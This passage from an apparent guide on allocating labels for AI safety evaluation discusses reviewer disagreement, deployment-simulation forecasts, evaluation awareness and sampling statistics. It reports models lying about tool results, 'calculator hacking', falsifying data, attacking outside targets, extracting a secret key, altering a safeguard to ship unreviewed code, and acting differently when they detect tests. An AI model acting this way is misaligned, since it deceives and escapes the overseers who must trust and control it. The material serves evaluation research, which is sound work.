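Some invented states have no single right label. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped four samples after human annotation showed that the scenarios were ambiguous and contained no clear user request, and four more because several labels were defensible. A team can therefore label a few scenarios to find out whether its generator produces bad ones before labeling hundreds.

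### Disagreement about hard cases

The states that a search favours may be harder to judge even when they are readable. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) describes how uncertainty sampling can collect a higher share of wrong labels than random choice would, if annotators make most of their mistakes on the examples the model is most uncertain about. Many of the injuries that Redwood's contractors wrote about were similarly borderline.

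Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. They included 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised or adversarial ones. Three reviewers judged whether each action was safe, needed approval or should be blocked. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52.

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

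If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means that the reviewers agreed 76% of the time.

But all three reviewers were language models that Turan had instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much people would disagree. The study also had no comparison group of easy actions, so it can't show that hard cases produce noisier labels. It does show how much a reviewer's tolerance for risk can matter, since the pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Asking more reviewers would not settle a difference like that, so someone at the company has to decide how much risk to accept and write that decision down.

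Better evidence comes from *CourtGuard* (2026), in which people judged whether chatbot replies were safe. They were unanimous on all 100 replies from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On replies to eight kinds of attack, they were unanimous 64% to 100% of the time, and about 86% on average. Attacks therefore made judging harder on the whole, though the effect varied by kind of attack.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) had two experts judge the actions of agents that operate phones, and found no clear difference in their agreement between representative and borderline cases. The 95% confidence interval for their kappa was 0.69 to 0.87 on 158 representative cases and 0.57 to 0.91 on 40 borderline ones. With so few borderline cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in agreement. Even the representative cases came from moments the researchers had picked because safety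 was at stake, so neither group resembles routine work.

### What repeat labels do to the budget

A team can reduce noise by asking several people about each state, but then it covers fewer states. The table shows what the team would get from 3,000 labels if each reviewer were wrong 20% of the time and the team took a majority vote.

| Reviewers per state | States covered | Wrong verdicts if errors are independent | Wrong verdicts if half the errors are shared |
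|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 600 | 6% | 11% |

The last column assumes that everyone gets 10% of the states wrong for the same reason, such as not recognising a disguised command. In that case, adding votes cannot bring the error rate below 10%, but a longer investigation or a better-qualified reviewer might.

In practice, getting two opinions on each case takes slightly more than twice as many labels as getting one, because some cases need a further decision. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labelled each of 27,819 cases with the action a safety system should take. They agreed on 85.5% of cases. The researchers sent 4,964 cases for a further decision, including 932 in which the two people agreed but an AI model did not. If each of those decisions counts as one more label, the average is about 2.2 labels per case. At that rate,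 the team's 3,000 labels would cover fewer than 1,400 states.

When only an average matters, labeling more items once is often better than labeling fewer items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared ways of using a fixed budget to rank competing systems. One rating per item gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many items, since many individual errors cancel out.

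A labeling error matters more when a single label may teach the assistant that a destructive command is safe. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) presents a method for deciding whether a second label on an old example would be more informative than a first label on a new one. In tests on image and tabular data, the method trained more accurate classifiers with far fewer labels than many alternatives. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) likewise finds that choosing which labels to recheck works better than rechecking at random.

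Rahtz and colleagues did this by training a small reward model and looking first at the sketches it fitted worst, which tended to contain serious mistakes. They corrected the mistakes, retrained the model and repeated this until they found no more problems. This method finds labels that conflict with the rest, but it can miss an error that reviewers make consistently, because the model will learn that error too.

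Rechecking every "unsafe" verdict adds little work in a random sample. If one session in 1,000 contains a failure and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the others, 3,000 sessions produce about 33 verdicts to recheck. In a set of attacks where reviewers call half the sessions unsafe, the same policy adds 50% to the number of reviews. Rechecking only "unsafe" verdicts misses failures that the first reviewer passed as safe, so the team also has to recheck some "safe" verdicts, starting with sessions where a mistake would do the most damage.

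## Which kind of state better predicts failures in deployment

Suppose the company is about to replace its coding assistant with a new version. The team of four could try the new version on a random sample of old sessions, or on sessions where earlier versions had failed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared these two kinds of sample for OpenAI's chatbots. Their method, Deployment Simulation, replays old conversations with a new model:

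1. Researchers draw user messages at random from the previous model's conversations and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. AI graders measure how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders measure the rates in the new model's real conversations.

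The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful replies, such as hateful content or bad responses to people in distress, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

The other sample, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", also consisted of real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison is therefore between random selection and selection for difficulty, and it doesn't cover states that an attacker invents.

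An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for both the forecasts and the outcomes, and no person labelled them. If the model missed some kind of failure in the simulation, it would probably miss it after the release too, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Nine categories had both kinds of forecast for each of three model changes, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, compared with 7 for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

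In five cases only one method was right, and each time it was the simulation. Three of the five concerned extremist content. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts couldn't show a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better, with nine right to the simulation's eight.

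Testing a new model on old failures can show that it no longer makes its predecessors' mistakes, but this is less useful for predicting new failures, because the test set may contain few of the states where only the new model goes wrong. A random sample of states from deployment contains those states as often as users bring them about.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

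| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method did best in the first row, where lying about tools became three times as common and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

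Assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as in the last release took much less work than the simulation and predicted about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is somewhat reassuring because the large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

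The simulation's rates for GPT-5.4 were also closer to the real rates than estimates from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They registered their first forecasts before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. OpenAI therefore did not have the final forecasts when it released the model.

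### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the prediction was off by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

Predictions from old conversations can be wrong because users start having different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulation was the main problem. They calculate that if it had reproduced those conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

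This is good evidence that ordinary states stay useful from one release to the next, at least when the releases are a few months apart. The researchers warn that it doesn't cover sudden changes in what a model can do. For example, if the new coding assistant gets access to the production database for the first time, no old session will show how it uses that access.

Much older conversations predict failures less accurately. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave predictions that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat predictions were still correct about which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases, so outside auditors without access to a company's logs can learn something from them.

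Later releases have added less evidence than they could have, partly because OpenAI changed its simulation too much to fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two kinds of sample raised different concerns. On the difficult prompts, the model did worse than GPT-5.5 on gore (71% of replies acceptable, down from 80%) and about the same on sexual content. The simulation forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and the only other significant change it forecast was an improvement on mental health. A developer with only one of these samples would have sent reviewers to the wrong place or missed a problem, but the card was published with the release, too early to show which.

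### Replaying a coding session

A chatbot's next reply is easy to regenerate. Rerunning a coding assistant's session is harder because it may involve hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased assistant run its commands on live systems could cause the damage the team is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the results of the commands. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, when a judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

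The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The team of four would need similar records to replay its own sessions, so it should save them in advance.

Some evidence suggests that such forecasts hold for coding agents. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

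### Models that recognise a test

Any test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It can make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves better during tests, or more dangerous, if the model takes risks because it believes the situation isn't real.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed full conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

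| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

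Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developers don't share. The model mostly recognised the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

The figures are strong evidence against invented tests but much weaker evidence against difficult cases in general. OpenAI points out that many of its safety tests come from real conversations and avoid the problem. A team that wants difficult states can therefore look for them in its logs first and invent only those it can't find there.

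For some dangers, a developer will have to invent the states. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated a coding assistant's working environment and had AI models compare the simulated sessions with real ones. When the simulated tasks were copies of the institute's ordinary work, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still judged the simulated sessions more test-like than real ones.

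Souly and colleagues divide the clues that a model is being tested into those in the environment and those in the task. Better simulation can remove a fake-looking file or an implausible user, but it can't disguise a task that almost never occurs in real use, such as an order to delete the production database. This matters less if the task would look just as suspicious in real use, because the model would then be equally likely to treat it as a test in both settings.

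Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Given one of each, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, counting ties as half. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

The models' verdicts on how realistic a conversation was depended partly on which model had written the assistant's side, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most realistic. The difference remained even when another model regenerated as many as nine of the last messages. A replayed conversation can therefore seem more or less like a test because of the old model's style, so a company should, where it can, replay conversations from the same family as the model it is testing.

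Replayed sessions may be losing some of their advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. A judge model still mistook Astra's simulated sessions for the real ones 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers the judge's result the better guide, because the original sessions came from a mixture of models.

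The awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour in the simulation. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. But this check relies on models writing down their suspicions, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

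### Failures that show only in users' reactions

A replay ends with the assistant's reply, so it can't show what happened next. In one ChatGPT conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote code that removed entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and reported that all the data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code could easily have approved it.

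The example comes from Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, which describes a way to find failures that nobody has thought to look for:

1. AI judges search old conversations for users who become more upset or frustrated as the conversation goes on.
2. The judges consider whether something the assistant did could have caused the change, and quote the evidence.
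3. AI models group the diagnoses to find common patterns.

Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. If labeling 3,000 random conversations would reveal 30 violations, labeling 3,000 of these might reveal about 60. The gain is modest compared with the speed-ups from Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor, but unlike the predictor, this method doesn't need a definition of failure.

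Some of the problems discovered would be hard to spot in a single reply. In one conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. It then invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. Each message might look plausible alone, and the judge found the problem by comparing them.

The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without instructions about what to expect. More capable judges did better on a separate test set, and their severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

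The drawback is that users have to suffer a failure before anyone finds it, and they have to notice it or at least react to it. In another example, the assistant helped a user write a plea for a gift card that looked like part of a romance scam. The possible victim wasn't in the conversation, and the judges flagged the conversation only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. If the team's coding assistant sends a password to an outside service but finishes the job, its user may be pleased and give the judges no reaction to flag.

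### What ordinary use would not have shown

The main weakness of any random sample is that it can miss rare failures, even with hundreds of thousands of AI labels. In its announcement, OpenAI says it doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The 1-in-200,000 figure is not in the research paper, which sets a stricter limit for ruling out new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues put that limit at about 1 in 35,000, based on about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and almost certainly at least ten times, which they assume is enough for their audit to detect it.

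There is little evidence for that assumption. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is the only new misbehaviour reported from the period, and it was fairly common. The coding assistant's database failure, which happens once in 100,000 actions, falls between the two limits. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million conversations.

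Testers who build dangerous situations can find such failures in a few hundred attempts. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK institute gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked other targets. Among other things, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked other targets in 2 of 500 runs.

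OpenAI's simulation on 54,218 ordinary coding tasks produced no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. But it revealed other serious problems, such as Astra extracting a service's secret key to read messages and changing a safeguard so it could release unreviewed code. These problems show how the model oversteps during everyday work, whereas the constructed tasks showed how far it might go when it had both a difficult goal and an open network.

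Evaluation awareness makes the institute's result harder to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the figures overstate the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

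A test that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. Astra also mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

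After finding a weakness, the developer also has to check that the repair works. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly test the final version. Finding the problem was useful to OpenAI, but outsiders had no independent evidence that the fix worked.

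Real use can reveal failures that constructed tests miss. IT Brief UK reports that when OpenAI let some of its staff use a model under close monitoring, the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company stopped access, built new tests from the incidents and improved the model before allowing restricted use again.

Another of OpenAI's tests followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident arose from difficult hacking problems, so OpenAI took similar problems and added a second, forbidden route to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, substantially attacked the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Nobody had built this test before the incident, but OpenAI could then use it to measure the behaviour far more often than real use would allow.

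### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from each query's chance of producing a dangerous reply. Researchers can estimate this chance even if the query usually produces a safe reply, so they can learn about rare failures without waiting for one.

Let p be the failure probability of the worst query among n. Under the method's assumptions, for large n,

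ln(1/p) = c × n^(−k).

The researchers estimate c and k from the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1-in-a-million chance of failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Then ln(1/p) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. The formula predicts the same proportional drop each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | ln(1/p) | Worst query's chance of failure |
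|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

A test with one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have looked clean.

The researchers tested this on AI-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts for the worst request were that close 72% of the time. They underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

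Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. Measuring whether a reply contains useful instructions takes hundreds of replies per request. Angell and colleagues reduced that number with their reweighted estimates, then used 30% of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst risks among the rest. The forecasts were reliable at several levels of harm.

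The team could apply the method to its database sessions. In a copy of the company's systems, it would run the new assistant many times from each of 1,000 saved states and have a program check each run for the destructive command. Reviewers would need to look closely only at the riskiest states, where a mistake by the program would distort the forecast most.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the result depends heavily on which ten states are the riskiest in the sample. In the experiments, the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, all of the same kind. They therefore leave out attacks unlike anything in the sample, as the reweighted estimates do.

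## How to divide one labelling budget

Ordinary sessions, difficult ones and invented attacks reveal different failures, so a team will usually want to label some of each. How many labels each type should get depends on what the team wants to know. Survey statisticians worked out much of the answer in the 1930s, and researchers who test AI models now use the same method.

Suppose the company pays for 10,000 labels, about three times what the team of four produces in a year. A filter flags one in 1,000 of the coding assistant's actions as risky, and 5% of the flagged actions are failures. The other actions are ordinary traffic, and one in 100,000 of them is a failure.

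| Group | Share of use, W | Failure rate, p | Failures per million actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Flagged traffic | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |

The overall rate is 60 failures per million actions. If the team labels a random sample of all traffic, it can expect to find about 0.6 failures and has a 55% chance of finding none. If it labels only flagged traffic, it can expect to find about 500.

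### The best split for measuring the failure rate

To estimate the overall rate, the team labels a random sample within each group, multiplies each group's observed failure rate by W and adds the results. If n is the number of labels in a group, the variance of this estimate is

Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the outcome varies from one action to the next. It is zero if the assistant always fails or never does, and highest when p is 0.5.

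As Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show, one more label in a group lowers that group's term by W² × p(1 − p) / [n(n + 1)], or roughly the square of W√(p(1 − p))/n. At the best split, another label would help equally in every group, as in the square-root rule that Uesato and colleagues proved for individual states. W√(p(1 − p))/n must therefore be the same everywhere, which gives

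n proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For rare failures it is almost the same as the square-root rule.

In the example, W√(p(1 − p)) is 0.00316 for ordinary traffic and 0.00022 for flagged traffic. Ordinary traffic should therefore get 9,355 labels (about 94%) and flagged traffic 645, even though five-sixths of the failures are in flagged traffic. Flagged traffic is such a small group that a moderate error in its failure rate barely changes the overall estimate. With 645 labels, the typical error (one standard deviation) in that rate is about 0.9 percentage points, which moves the overall estimate by only 9 failures per million. Ordinary traffic adds a typical error of 33 per million to the overall estimate, even with 9,355 labels.

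The two errors combine to 34 per million, compared with 77 for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need about 53,000 labels to get the same error. That error is still more than half the true rate, so 10,000 labels give only a rough estimate.

The 9,355 labels in ordinary traffic are useful even though the team has a 91% chance of finding no failures there. If it finds none, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in ordinary traffic is below about one in 3,000. If it had labelled only flagged traffic and assumed that ordinary traffic never fails, it would have estimated about 50 failures per million, closer to the truth than the best split usually gets. But it would have been right only by luck, because the assistant could have been failing in 1% of ordinary actions and the team would have had no evidence of it.

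### Why the goal decides the split

If the team wants to estimate harm, it multiplies each group's figure by the cost of a failure there:

n proportional to W × cost × √(p(1 − p)).

If a failure in flagged traffic is 100 times as harmful as one in ordinary traffic, flagged traffic should get about 87% of the labels. The next table gives the typical errors, as a percentage of the true value, for five ways to divide the 10,000 labels.

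| Split | Ordinary labels | Flagged labels | Failures found | Error in failure rate | Error in harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample of all traffic | 9,990 | 10 | 0.6 | 129% | 141% |
| Best for the failure rate | 9,355 | 645 | 32 | 56% | 17% |
| Half and half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 75% | 6% |
| Best for harm | 1,266 | 8,734 | 437 | 148% | 5% |
| Flagged traffic only | 0 | 10,000 | 500 | Unknown | Unknown |

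The last row suits a team that wants failures to train on, at least until the failures start to repeat, while the second suits a team that wants to tell its managers how often the assistant fails. The even split is nearly as good as the best one for harm, gives a reasonably good estimate of the failure rate and finds 250 failures, so it suits a team that needs all three.

Labels may also differ in price. Morikawa and colleagues adjust the rule for this by dividing each group's figure by the square root of the price of a label in that group. If a flagged action takes 20 minutes to judge and an ordinary one takes five, a flagged label costs four times as much, so the ratio of flagged to ordinary labels should be half what it would be at equal prices.

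Deciding whether to release an update calls for another split. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) consider a developer who wants to know whether a new version answers more questions correctly than the old one, fewer, or about the same number. An AI judge predicts the outcome for every question. People then label one question at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough to decide.

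Suppose the judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version answers one question correctly, and a 1% probability that the versions do equally well. On a second question, it rates each version as equally likely to be the only correct one. Neyman allocation would label the second question ten times as often because its outcome is much less certain. But if the judge is wrong about the first question, the old version may be the only correct one, and a single label showing this would count heavily against the update. The statistical test has to allow for such a result on every question that is rarely labelled, so evidence accumulates slowly even if none occurs.

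Zhou and colleagues therefore set a minimum labelling rate for each question, in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. The minimum for the first question is about twice the minimum for the second. Their method needed fewer labels in total than any alternative they tried. Neyman allocation used more labels when the judge was right 99.9% of the time than when it was right 93.3% of the time. The researchers measured correct answers rather than safety, but a team that trusts a filter has a similar problem, because a variance-based rule will check fewer actions as the filter becomes more confident that most of them are safe.

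### When nobody knows the failure rates

Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the team is still trying to learn. One solution is to label a small pilot sample first. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a pilot of ten labels per group and adds half a success and half a failure to each group's results. Without this adjustment, a group with no failures in the pilot would appear to have no variation in outcomes, and the formula would give it no more labels.

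A pilot that small works only when failures are fairly common. In the example, ten labels from ordinary traffic with no failures among them would give an adjusted failure rate of 4.5%, thousands of times too high. The flagged pilot also has a 60% chance of finding no failures. The two groups would then look equally risky, so the formula would divide the remaining labels by size alone. Flagged traffic would get about ten more, and the result would be no better than random sampling.

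Morikawa and colleagues measured how much error a misleading pilot can cause. In a simulation with five groups and failure rates from 2% to 35%, methods that relied on a small pilot had squared errors 4 to 79 times as large as those of the ideal split. Giving every group the same number of labels was only 36% to 49% worse than ideal. The researchers' method, which accounts for uncertainty in each group's variance when assigning each new label, stayed within about 15% of the ideal. A team with little prior evidence should therefore start with equal numbers and adjust them gradually.

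Another option is to replace the pilot with an AI model's uncertainty. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a smaller model answer each test question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers disagree. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, this reduced the number of labels needed by 22.9% on average. They also add 0.75 to √(p(1 − p)) so that no group is neglected, which is a sensible precaution for exam questions but far too strong for rare failures. Because the square root never exceeds 0.5, the added constant always outweighs it, and in the example above flagged traffic would get only 13 of the 10,000 labels.

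A model's scores can also misrepresent where outcomes vary. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a system whose scores implied that outcomes in the highest-scoring group barely varied, although people approved only 77% of that group's items. As a result, the rule for dividing labels gave the group too few. Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum quota for each group, partly because a rule that optimises one average may neglect a small group that matters for safety.

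### States that today's traffic does not contain

If a state never occurs in today's traffic, W is zero and the formula gives it no labels. Its weight has to come from a judgement about future use and attackers.

Suppose the company will soon let its assistant read email, so attackers could send it forged orders. The security staff estimate that during an attack campaign, one action in 10,000 would be a response to a forged order. They guess the assistant would obey 20% of these orders, and each one it obeyed would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary failures. Failures in flagged traffic are still 100 times as harmful as ordinary ones. The weight of forged orders is the chance of a campaign divided by 10,000.

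| Chance of a campaign | Expected harm from forged orders, per million actions | Labels on forged orders, out of 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 200 | 158 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,382 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 4,449 |

The table counts harm in units of one ordinary failure. Today's traffic produces about 5,000 units per million actions, so forged orders could be a minor problem or the largest one, depending on their assumed probability. The staff may have no good way to choose between 1% and 10%, and labels can't help them. An error in the assumed harm has the same effect, since the formula multiplies harm by probability.

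The team can avoid some of this difficulty by estimating separately how often an attack will happen and how the assistant will respond. With 400 labels on forged orders, it can estimate a 20% failure rate to within about two percentage points, whatever the probability of a campaign. It can multiply that rate by a new probability whenever its view of the attackers changes. In this example, a reserve of a few hundred labels is easier to defend than any row of the table. The estimate applies only to forgeries like those the team wrote, so part of the reserve should go to forgeries by people who did not see the first set.

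### A mixed sample in a working content filter

OpenAI used all three approaches to train a filter for undesired content, such as hateful threats and encouragement of self-harm. As Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe it, each round worked like this:

1. The researchers drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest filter.
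2. They selected some items at random, some with high scores for a type of undesired content, and some with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain.
3. They combined the three sets and sampled from them again, weighting each type of source by the square root of its number of items. A source with 100 times as many items as another therefore had only ten times the weight.
4. People labelled the result, and the researchers retrained the filter.

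The researchers compared this mixture with purely random selection over three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 items and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the mixed sample contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. Individual categories were 10 to 22 times as common in the mixed sample, with the largest gain for hateful threats, the rarest category. At those rates, 2,000 labels would include about 13 hateful threats with the mixture and fewer than one with random selection. The filter trained on the mixture also improved more in every category on a separate set of real traffic.

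Random choice did about as well as active choice for pairs of chatbot replies, where most candidates were useful. In Markov and colleagues' experiment, nearly 97% of random items were harmless, so there was much more to gain from active choice. They tested only the full mixture, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from high scores and how much from uncertainty.

Selecting content by high score or by uncertainty misses harmful content that the filter scores as harmless with high confidence. The random part of the sample can include such content, but only as often as it occurs in traffic. OpenAI's staff therefore also tried by hand to make each new filter fail before release. They found, for example, that a filter gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", apparently because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets. They wrote or generated new examples to correct such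 mistakes, and used generated examples for categories that were still too rare after several rounds.

OpenAI withdrew its older text-moderation models in October 2025 and recommended a newer one. It has also changed how it uses expert judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal model, Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and decides whether a piece of content breaks it. OpenAI trained the model by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When a policy changes, staff can edit the text, which is faster than retraining a filter. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers other developers a set of such written policies.

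According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, filters trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of Google's work, describes a method for using far fewer. A language model labels a large pool, and experts label only the confusing cases, where the model's positive and negative examples overlap. The method reportedly cut training data by a factor of up to 10,000, but it has the same blind spot as uncertainty sampling.

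### One sample for finding violations and measuring them

OpenAI chose its mixture for training, so the 40% is not an estimate of how much traffic is undesired. Social media companies need that kind of estimate for their own platforms. Meta has people review a sample of content views to estimate what share show content that breaks its rules. Pinterest wants a daily estimate for its own platform, but violations are so rare that a simple random sample contains few of them.

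Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe Pinterest's solution. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives every item some chance of selection, including those the risk model scores as harmless. An AI model labels the sample, people check a random part of it, and reweighting corrects the estimate of the overall rate. Over a year of daily use, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

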